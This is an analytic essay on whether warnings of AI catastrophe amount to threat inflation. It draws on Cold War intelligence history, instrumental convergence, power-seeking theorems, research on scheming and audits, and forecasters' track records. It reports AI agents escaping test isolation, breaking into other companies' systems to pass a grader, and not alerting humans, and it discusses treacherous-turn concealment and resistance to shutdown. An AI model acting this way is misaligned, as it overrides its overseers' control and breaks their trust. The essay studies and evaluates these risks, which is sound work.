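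*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, follows an invented company called OpenBrain in detail, month by month, as its AI takes over AI research. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and a misaligned AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of its AI, and humanity survives, although a small group ends up with enormous power.

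El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, says that *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book both assert that superintelligence "will almost certainly destroy or render humanity obsolete within the next decade". This describes *AI 2027* poorly, since the scenario has an ending in which people survive. El Louadi is more careful when comparing the two works, and says that only the book presents its argument as a certainty.

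Kokotajlo's team offered the story as a forecast of roughly how events might go, so they can't dismiss every error as fiction. But they did not say that it would probably all happen on schedule. When they published it, 2027 was their single most likely year for the arrival of AI that outperforms people across the board, and their median estimates were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80% chance that it is wrong.

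AI 2027 is open about its uncertainty, but its title gives no hint of it, and many people will remember the date and the deaths but not the probabilities. This creates a real risk of inflation. To judge how likely a disaster is, readers need to examine the support for Kokotajlo's separate estimate of about 80%, which is far above the expert medians. The details of the story don't help with this, because each one makes the story as a whole less likely to come true.

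## Inferring hostile intent from capability

People warning of a threat often infer what an adversary intends from what it could do, without separate evidence of what it wants. Kaufmann's fourth marker, circularity, covers the worst version, in which the presumed intention is treated as proof of the presumed weapon, and the reverse. Warnings about AI invite the same suspicion because nobody has seen how a superintelligence behaves, so the case for fearing one rests largely on what a very capable system would have reason to do.

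### Capability, intent and the spiral model

In *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma* (1958), the political scientist J. David Singer proposed a simple formula:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because threat is capability multiplied by hostile intent, it is zero if either is zero. British submarines carry enough nuclear missiles to destroy many American cities, but Americans don't worry about them because they think Britain has almost no hostile intent.

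Many planners prefer to set intent aside and prepare for whatever a rival is able to do, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show what a rival plans to do with them, and intentions can change much faster than arsenals. Jervis (1978) adds in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that even a government satisfied with the status quo cannot bind its successors. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo cites the strongest form of this view, the realist John Mearsheimer's claim that states must "assume the worst" about one another's intentions.

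Richard Perle, a former assistant secretary of defense, argued that if Americans were in doubt about Soviet intentions, they should build more weapons. They would need the weapons if the Soviets were aggressive, he said, and would only have wasted money if not.

Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, replies that unnecessary arming can provoke a rival as well as waste money. A peaceful rival may see the new weapons as a threat and arm itself in response, which looks like proof that it was hostile all along. Jervis calls this the spiral model. In 1950, for example, Secretary of State Dean Acheson was sure that China would not feel threatened by American troops advancing through Korea towards its border. When China intervened, American leaders concluded that it was implacably hostile, since they believed they had given it no cause for alarm.

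Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because threats are dramatic and cooperation is easy to overlook. For example, few American officials drew any conclusion from the Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War. But he warns against seeing a spiral of misunderstanding in every worsening quarrel. The United States and Japan grew more hostile throughout the 1930s because Japan was determined to dominate China and the United States was determined to stop it. A better understanding of each other's aims would not have removed the conflict.

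If an analyst has no independent evidence of intent and estimates it from capability, Singer's formula counts capability twice and adds no information about intent. This reasoning is weak, and it becomes circular if the analyst also estimates capability from intent, as the US Air Force did when it worked out the size of the Soviet bomber fleet from the targets it assumed the Soviets meant to hit.

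### Team B

In 1976 a presidential advisory board that thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union persuaded the agency's director, George Bush, to let outsiders examine the secret evidence. Two panels studied technical questions. A third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and now known as Team B, studied what the Soviets wanted. The CIA printed its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), but did not endorse it.

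The report says the organisers chose members known for a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the official one. An internal CIA memo, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, also says the selection was deliberate. Two years later, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) found that this choice had predetermined the outcome. The committee thought the two technical panels had been useful, and it did not judge whose estimates were right.

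Team B's main complaint was that CIA analysts were "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. Because Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders did too. This was a reasonable criticism, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) contends that American analysts still make the mistake. Soviet war plans were offensive, but a plan to win a war if one comes does not show a wish to start it. The political scientist Richard Betts later pointed out that Team B had failed to distinguish the two.

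Team B's treatment of submarines is the clearest case of circularity. The United States hides part of its nuclear force in submarines, and a Soviet method of finding them in the open ocean would have put that force at risk. According to the official 1975 estimate, the Soviets had little chance of developing such a method within ten years. Team B started by assuming that finding the submarines was among the highest Soviet priorities, and said that any other conclusion would be "totally uncharacteristic of the Soviets". It pointed to heavy Soviet research spending. Nobody had found a working system, but Team B called this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret.

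Team B treated the failure to find a Soviet submarine-detection system as a hint that one was being concealed. Finding a system would also have confirmed its view of Soviet aims, so no result of the search could have counted against that view. The obvious alternative explanation was that submarines are very hard to find and Soviet research had not succeeded. However, Team B wrote only that the Soviets "could" have deployed such a system, and it asked for a review by neutral scientists. It also had reason to object to a confident ten-year forecast about a programme that American analysts only partly understood.

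Team B read Soviet restraint in a similar way, attributing it less to prudence than to a calculation that the balance of forces was still unfavourable. It expected bolder behaviour once the balance shifted. Under this theory, a cautious Soviet Union and a reckless one would have the same aims. But the theory did imply a forecast, that the danger might peak between about 1980 and 1983. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, but the Soviet Union did not make the bid for victory in the early 1980s that Team B had feared.

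The report was also inconsistent about mirror-imaging, because it inferred a Soviet plan from an American one. It admitted there was evidence that the Soviets intended their new Backfire bomber for targets in Europe and China, since they had few tanker aircraft and had mostly flown it on short missions. But it stressed that the Backfire could reach the United States if refuelled, and noted that the Americans planned to use a shorter-range bomber that way. Team B forecast perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, but the Soviets had 235.

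Explaining away reassurance, as Team B did, is common. Yarhi-Milo drew on more than 30,000 archival documents to study how American and British leaders judged Soviet and Nazi intentions. She argues that leaders who start out more hawkish are less likely to believe even gestures of goodwill that require sacrifice, and may treat them as attempts to deceive.

### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

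The AI counterpart of Mearsheimer's argument is "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would find many of the same things useful. Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the full argument, which goes roughly like this:

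1. It is hard to specify exactly what people want, so an AI may end up with a goal that differs from what its developers intended. King Midas had this problem when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that he could no longer eat.
2. Whatever the goal is, the AI is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, gains resources and becomes more capable.
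3. AI may come to far surpass people, perhaps by repeatedly improving itself.
4. When people notice that something is wrong, they will try to switch the AI off or change its goal. Either would prevent it from achieving the goal it has, so it has a reason to resist.
5. An AI far more capable than people would probably succeed in resisting.

Mearsheimer derives rivalry from states' situation, whatever their character. The instrumental convergence argument similarly derives resistance from an AI's situation, without assuming that the AI wants power for its own sake. The argument is not circular, because it never uses the predicted behaviour to prove the capability. But it also needs a premise about the AI's goals, which can't be inferred from capability alone. If developers learned to give AI exactly the goals they intended, the argument would fail at its first step, however capable the AI became.

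Some critics make the opposite inference, from intelligence to good intentions. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Bostrom, however, argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, so intelligence by itself is poor evidence of either kindness or danger.

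Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, objects that the argument is anthropomorphic. He points out that people evolved to want to survive and machines did not, and concludes that it is a mistake to attribute desires and a will to live to machines. This is a good objection to many newspaper stories about AI, but not to Omohundro's argument, which doesn't assume a desire to live. A chess program protects its queen without fear, because positions without a queen usually lead to fewer wins. Mueller's objection is stronger against the assumption that a real AI has one stable goal and pursues it in every situation, as a chess program does. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given system does this.

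A different objection is that AI needs people. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that people mine the metals, build the chip factories and run the power plants on which AI depends. They think a superintelligence would recognise this and try to preserve humanity, so cooperation is much more likely than conflict. This argument assumes that an AI would value its own continued operation, which is an idea Mueller rejects. An AI that depended on people might also keep them alive without leaving them in charge, just as farmers depend on their cattle and still decide what happens to them. Richards and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that a fully automated economy would take a long time to build, and that each major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene.

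### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues formalized part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied simplified worlds in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and a *reward function* assigns a value to each state. An *optimal policy* is a way of acting that collects the most reward over time. They defined the "power" of a state as, roughly, how well an optimal agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions, so a state with high power is a good starting point for many goals.

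Suppose a machine can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then settle permanently in any of nine others. If its reward function gives the ten final states different values, chosen at random, the "off" state will be the best one only one time in ten. The other nine times, the optimal policy is to stay on.

The theorems extend this reasoning to more complicated worlds. They cover every rearrangement of any reward function's values among the states. If one choice leads to a set of options that contains a copy of everything available after the other, plus more, then at least as many of the rearranged functions favour the first choice as the second. The result depends on the layout of the world, so it requires no assumption about the agent's character.

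This is a real proof, but several steps separate it from a prediction about an AI product:

- It concerns perfectly optimal agents, and real systems are not perfect at anything so general.
- It counts reward functions, and developers do not choose theirs at random. In the example above, they could deliberately choose the one in ten that favours switching off.
- A system may not adopt its training reward as its goal. Turner himself argued this in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022).
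- Power in the theorems means keeping options open. A machine that prefers to stay on has power in this sense, but it is a long way from there to disempowering humanity.

The theorems therefore support the argument's second step, that some things are useful for most goals, but they do not show how strongly a trained system would pursue those things. Thorstad raised the same objection to Carlsmith's report.

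### When good behaviour becomes evidence of concealment

Bostrom also describes a "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned AI might behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it, and stop once it was strong enough to get its way. Team B believed something similar about the Soviet Union. This possibility is a sound reason to give less weight to good behaviour in tests, but the argument becomes circular if someone claims that good behaviour shows the AI is hiding something.

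Bayes' rule makes the difference clear. Suppose a tester starts out thinking that there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned.

| How often a misaligned model passes a test | How often a well-aligned model passes | Chance of misalignment after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (it hides the problem perfectly) | 95% | 20% |
| 60% (it sometimes slips up) | 95% | 14% |

If a misaligned model can conceal its intent perfectly, passing a test leaves the estimated probability that it is misaligned at 20%. If concealment is imperfect, a pass lowers the estimate slightly. Five passes would lower it to about 2%, but only if the tests were independent, and a model that can recognise one test can probably recognise the others. A pass would raise the estimate only if misaligned models passed more often than well-aligned ones, and there is usually no reason to expect that.

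Someone who suspects concealment should be able to name a result that would make it less likely. One such result would be that a model behaves the same way whether or not it appears to recognise that it is being tested. Audits could provide another. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth had less access to the model. If auditors could reliably find planted aims in models of a given kind, finding none in an ordinary model would be real evidence that it had none. The evidence would be weaker for a much more capable model, which might hide its aims better, so auditors would need to repeat the exercise as models improve.

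None of the three claims depends on the circular argument. Claim A, the extinction statement, attributes no aims to AI, and Amodei's call for a slowdown in claim C started from an attack that had already happened. Yudkowsky's claim B needs only the weaker premise that the good behaviour of today's models is little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. That is consistent, but reassuring tests can hardly lower his high probability, so it depends mostly on theory. A defender of claim B who discounted those tests but cited every misbehaving model as confirmation would be making Team B's mistake.

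### What experiments on AI models can show

Researchers use the word "scheming" for an AI covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers were fond of their animals, hoped for a great discovery and relied heavily on striking anecdotes. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed films of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from the teachers. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, vague hypotheses and a readiness to describe a model's output in terms of beliefs and desires. They conclude that much of the evidence for scheming is weaker than it looks,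 but not that scheming is impossible.

A controlled comparison would give better evidence than an anecdote, which can be a fluke. Researchers could give a model two sets of equally hard coding tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. If the model did reliably worse on one set without disclosing it, the gap would be hard to dismiss.

Such a gap would be good evidence that the model had a disposition its developers did not intend, but poor evidence that it wanted power, because a quirk of its training could produce the same result.

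A model's written reasoning is harder to interpret. If a model wrote that it was acting to keep its goals from being changed, that would resemble what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But its developers might have wanted it to have those goals, and the caution that Summerfield and colleagues urge about reading motives into a model's words would fully apply.

### Where the comparison with hostile states fails

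Jervis points out that it is very hard to check a probabilistic judgment about another country without many similar cases. If an analyst says that a state is probably aggressive and it turns out to be peaceful, the analyst may still have judged the odds correctly. The Cold War happened only once, so nobody could measure how often the Soviet Union would have attacked. AI researchers, however, can run the same model thousands of times, change one detail of its situation, and measure how its behavior changes.

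They can also alter the model and test it again, which Cold War planners could not do with the Soviet leadership. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to consider rules against covert action before it acted. The share of test runs in which it took covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The real improvement may be smaller, because the training also made o3 more likely to recognise tests, and the researchers found that recognising a test by itself reduced covert behaviour. Repeated testing gives people much better evidence about today's models than Team B had about the Soviets, but they can't directly test systems that do not exist yet.

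The comparison also fails on hostile intent. Singer's formula gives a threat of zero when there is no intent to harm, but some things can do harm without intending to. A dam, for example, has no intentions but can flood a valley. Yudkowsky's *Time* essay makes the same point about an AI that "does not love you, nor does it hate you" and has other uses for your atoms. The Hugging Face attacks required no malice either, since the agents were trying to raise a score.

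The more careful advocates do not claim that a machine would hate people, so critics who ask why it would are not answering their argument. But these advocates still have to show that an AI is likely to have a goal that conflicts with what people need, and that it would pursue that goal far enough to do serious harm. Neither the power-seeking theorems nor tests on today's models measure how far a superintelligence would pursue such a goal.

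## Whether confirming and contrary evidence are held to the same standard

Kaufmann's third marker is a double standard for evidence. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) accuses AI leaders of this, writing that they amplify every bit of confirming evidence "in ominous terms and without qualification". Anyone can misjudge a single report, so one overreaction proves little. A person's whole record is more revealing, especially how they responded when a prediction failed.

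### How to audit a record

1. List the speaker's dated predictions, including the forgotten ones.
2. Decide what would count as failure before looking at what happened.
3. Score the predictions whose deadlines have passed.
4. Check whether the misses changed the speaker's view.

The list should cover the whole record, both hits and misses, because critics and admirers each remember the cases that support their view. It should include false alarms such as the viral posts about chatbots plotting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Brown (2026) reported in *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* that those posts did not hold up.

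One of Amodei's forecasts shows why failure has to be defined early. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was already true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. He was roughly right if he meant Anthropic's code, but he missed his deadline if he meant all code everywhere. Sharp also cites Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Amodei gave a range of one to five years for that, so nobody can call it a miss before 2030.

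When a forecast comes with a probability, the usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. If the event never happens, a 90% forecast scores 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores 0.36. Few of the predictions below came with a probability, so most can be judged only roughly.

Suppose a person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, sees a 25% chance of a serious incident this year, and would raise the risk estimate to 30% if one happened. Then a year without an incident must lower the estimate to about 3%, because 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 3.3% = 10%. A person who would go up to 30% after an incident but stay at 10% after a quiet year is applying a double standard. A sceptic who lowers the estimate after quiet years but doesn't raise it after incidents is applying one too.

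### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI admitted in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

Many researchers thought the danger from GPT-2 was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academics in the field as largely negative. The digital-rights group EFF objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, approved of a gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he doubted "all the fanfare was warranted".

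OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. By then, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", although outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. In a survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk.

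GPT-2 did not produce the feared flood of fakes, so the warning was too strong for that model. But OpenAI had described its decision as an experiment, looked for misuse, and released the model when it found little, which is ordinary updating. Sharp says Amodei and his colleagues believed GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release to the world", but leaves out their doubts. Later models did prove useful to propagandists, but it would be unfair to count that in favor of the 2019 decision, which concerned GPT-2.

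OpenAI now takes a harsher view of the episode, and its *How we think about safety and alignment* cites GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who worked on the release, disputes this. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his complaint that the company now seems to want "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it acts. Brundage is right that a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never arrives. But people who recommend precautions can never be wrong if no outcome could show that a precaution was excessive.

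### Help with biological weapons

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate committee there was a substantial risk that in two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. That autumn Gopal and colleagues, a group of biosecurity researchers, went further, arguing that publicly releasing the weights of future models (the numbers a model learns in training) would spread the ability to obtain pandemic viruses, because anyone could download the weights and strip out the safeguards.

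The evidence came from an exercise in which 17 people questioned an open model with its safeguards removed. Some obtained much of the information they were looking for. But there was no comparison group with only a search engine, so the exercise could not show how much the model had added.

Controlled studies soon made that comparison. In January 2024, the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written by teams with a chatbot and those written by teams with only the internet. The same month, OpenAI published a trial with 100 participants. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for biology experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

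Newer models did better in written tests. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 after a small trial in which people using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on a planning task as people without it. A larger trial that summer tested 153 novices in a laboratory. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few people finished that the result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, and the group with AI did slightly better on most individual tasks.

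These results count against the strongest claims about the models of 2023 to 2025. They don't settle Amodei's forecast, because he predicted only a "substantial risk" and his window ran to mid-2026, by which time the models were much more capable. An advocate who cites the 17-person exercise and leaves out the laboratory trial is applying a double standard, and so is a critic who cites RAND's 2024 result as if it described the models of 2026. OpenAI's conduct is evidence against a double standard, since it tested its own worry and published a weak result.

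### The AI 2027 dates

Before the month-by-month scenario *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median date for an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, had already moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept 2027, which was still his most likely year, partly because it "would be annoying to change". Critics still often treat the scenario's changing dates as a prophecy that the team keeps postponing.

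In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the AI 2027 authors now expected AI to code on its own in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo agreed that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, but his own median for fully automated coding was late 2029. The later dates seem to have come from a forecasting model that defaulted to his co-author Eli Lifland's settings. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct such misreadings, and they changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

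Three months after releasing its forecasting model, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of results from newly tested AI models and a higher estimate of how quickly AI was improving.

A forecaster's median is the date they think is as likely to be too early as too late, so a single median can't be proved wrong. The direction of the revisions is more informative. Kokotajlo's team updated honestly, moving its dates later when progress was slower than expected and earlier when it picked up, and giving reasons that others could check.

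### Outside tests of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. It said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and it gave access to only a few dozen organisations so that they could repair their software first. The decision resembled the earlier withholding of GPT-2, but this time outsiders could check the claim within days.

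The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of its expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. But the simulation had no defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model could successfully attack a well-defended network. Separately, the security company AISLE reported that small, freely available models could also spot several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, if someone first pointed them to the right piece of code.

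Nothing here suggests that Anthropic applied a double standard. The tests supported its main claim but did not settle whether the worst case was possible, and Anthropic relaxed its restrictions as its safeguards improved. In November 2026, it made Claude Fable 5.2 generally available with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and kept the Mythos version of the same underlying model for approved organisations.

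### An incident and its retelling

The dispute over the Hugging Face incident was sharper because people could compare a dramatic story with OpenAI's own account. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a test of hacking ability got around the controls meant to isolate them, left messages for one another, and broke into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems looking for ways to pass the test. Most of the agents already had the answers but reasoned that the grader would reject them. The grader would have accepted those answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

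The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold this in August 2026 as the rise and fall of three "secret AI civilizations". *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints a rebuttal by the consciousness scientist Anil Seth, who objected to phrases such as "giddy with excitement" and "died trying" and argued that they distract from the test's lax security. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, thinks OpenAI itself encouraged this way of talking.

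Most of the startling events in the story did happen. Axios summarised them in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026): about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. OpenAI confirms that agents divided up the work and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. The retelling exaggerated the agents' unity and inner life. In OpenAI's account, agents also got in one another's way, some refused to take part, and the group was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

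OpenAI's reassurances deserve the same scrutiny. The company reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when it runs with the setup customers use, and that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so catching the same incident is an easy test. The outside investigators, from METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models) and Redwood Research, found that none of the agents that had ethical doubts tried to alert a human. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company treats the problem as too ordinary.

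The company did change its view in one respect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

Some of those who dismissed the incident did worse. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, says that the agents were not "cheating" or "hacking" but had not been properly restricted. The restrictions were inadequate, but using stolen access to break into another company's servers is hacking by any normal definition. Doctorow (2026), in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, says the warnings come from AI insiders who have frightened themselves silly. That explanation would fit a true warning as well as a false one, so no incident could count against it.

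### The record of those who predicted a stall

In January 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun kept arguing that language models were a dead end, and he may yet be right, although the example he gave to support this failed.

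Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. Current measurements show no wall. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete 50% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's tasks mostly involve software, but models have also improved on the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

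Marcus has a partial defence. The 2022 essay recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods, and in 2025 he argued that newer systems vindicated him because they write and run code. That is a fair point about how progress happened, but the essay's title would hardly have led readers to expect progress this fast. Marcus was also right that reliability would remain a problem. In November 2026, Google researchers tested leading models on questions that people find easy, and the best five averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently.

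Marcus has also committed in advance to a test of his view, as the audit requires of everyone. In December 2024 he and Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, so neither can easily redefine success afterwards.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls sceptics who said that AI would be dangerous only if someone could "magically" get billions of dollars of computing power and scale models up a thousandfold. Companies then did much of this by ordinary means. A sceptic who replaces such an objection with a new one, without becoming less confident, applies the same double standard as an advocate who forgets a false alarm.

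### Powerful or uncontrollable

The failure of the stall predictions helps the advocates less than it may seem to, because evidence that AI is powerful is not evidence that people can't control it. METR's 27-hour figure measures what a model can finish when asked. In the UK institute's test, Mythos attacked a simulated network because the testers told it to, so the result is evidence of obedience as much as danger. The biology trials concern people misusing a model, which is easier when the model is obedient.

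The Hugging Face incident is different because no human told the agents to attack anyone. Cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward said that the system had cheated on its task and denied that it had "gone rogue" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). His account rules out rebellion but not a loss of control. In *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026), researchers warn that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. Still, the agents were running with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about how models behave with full ones.

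Capability affects control indirectly, since a more capable model is harder to contain. But an advocate who infers loss of control from rising test scores also needs evidence that safeguards are failing to keep up. Amodei's case for a slowdown, claim C, avoids this leap because it cites both faster progress and an actual failure of containment. For claim B, rapid progress makes it more likely that someone will build superintelligence soon, but it is much weaker evidence about whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

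The same standard applies if developers repeat such tests with stronger safeguards and more capable agents. Amodei should worry less about a runaway swarm if the agents stay within their limits, and the people who blamed one badly secured test should worry more if the agents break out again.

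## Who gains and who pays when AI dangers are stressed

Domestic politics explanations of threat inflation start from the fact that people who judge evidence unfairly often have something to gain from the answer. Friedman gives the fullest version in his chapter for the Cato Institute, where he asks who would benefit if a country responded to a threat and who would pay.

### Concentrated and diffuse interests

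Friedman builds on the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why small groups so often beat large ones in politics. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on a weapon that a country of 330 million people doesn't need. Each person pays about $3, which is too little to justify the time it would take to study the issue. The manufacturer gets $1 billion, so it will gladly pay experts and lobbyists to argue that the weapon is vital. Anyone who campaigned against it would do all the work while everyone else shared the saving, so most people leave the job to others, which economists call free-riding.

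In Friedman's account, a country's reaction to a threat therefore depends heavily on how the costs and benefits of responding are spread:

| | Many people share the cost | A few people bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people get the benefit** | Exaggeration and expensive policies | An open fight, and a more balanced response |
| **Many people share the benefit** | Indifference | Neglect |

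Taxpayers share the cost of American defence spending, but its benefits are concentrated. The armed services get budgets, contractors get orders, and members of Congress get bases and factories in their districts. Contractors issue few warnings themselves because their bias is obvious. Instead, they fund nominally independent analysts and leave the detailed warnings to officers and politicians. Friedman adds that the hype may even increase when a threat disappears, because the people who made a living from it now have to defend their jobs. Resistance grows when the burden falls on particular people. Those likely to be drafted and killed in Vietnam, for example, learned more about the war and were more likely to oppose it.

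Competition between interested parties doesn't guarantee a correct answer. During the missile gap debate, the armed services competed for the same money, and all of their forecasts were far too high.

### Gains and losses from AI warnings

| Group | What belief in the danger does for it | What a specific measure would do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | Makes their products look powerful and gets them a say in the rules, but angers voters | A pause would delay their best products; licensing would cost money but might keep rivals out |
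| Smaller and open-weight developers | Makes people doubt that they can be trusted with AI | Licensing could cost more than they can afford, unless the law exempts them |
| Chipmakers | Threatens sales if fear slows the building of data centres | A cap on computing power would cut demand directly |
| Investors | Raises share prices if they take danger as a sign of power, and lowers them if they expect strict rules | A pause would delay their returns |
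| Safety nonprofits | Brings donations, attention and jobs | A pause would achieve what some of them want, at little cost to them |
| Evaluators, who test AI models | Brings work and influence | Compulsory audits would guarantee them customers |
| Defence contractors | Helps them mainly if the fear is of losing to China | A pause could cost them contracts, unless it exempted military AI |
| The public | Brings protection if the danger is real, and needless worry if it isn't | A pause would delay new medicines; audits might raise prices slightly |

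Friedman's theory supports critics less than they might expect. A pause would cost a few rich companies heavily, while everyone would benefit if the danger is real. This case falls in the bottom right of the grid, where the likely result is neglect.

Threat inflation theory suggests that the dangers of AI are exaggerated when fear of them is used to justify public spending. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, points out that defence contractors building AI weapons benefit from "brandishing the prospect of Chinese or Russian victory". Taxpayers would share the cost of that spending, as they did during the missile gap.

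Nonprofits and evaluators get less scrutiny than the companies, but Friedman's explanation of why defence analysts hype threats fits them fairly well. People who choose to study weapons already tend to think weapons matter, their funders expect certain questions, and without threats they would get fewer invitations to testify. Similar pressures could apply to someone who joined an AI safety group out of worry and now depends on worried donors. Friedman thinks such pressures mostly lead people to speak selectively rather than lie.

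### Danger as advertising

The critics' simplest theory is that warnings about AI help sell it, because people will assume that a system capable of killing everyone is also capable of doing their accounts. Lindsay, who thinks the chance of artificial general intelligence arriving by 2041 is close to zero, says that visions of an AI paradise and of an AI apocalypse both help to sell products. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of men so brilliant that their creations must be dangerous, and that its leaders now seem to believe it.

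Ball's article calls the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself", but it also mentions warnings from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI. Alexander makes a similar point about the company heads. Amodei was already debating the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he had a job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they would cooperate. This is good evidence that he did not invent the worry to sell a product, though his company could still benefit from a worry he sincerely holds.

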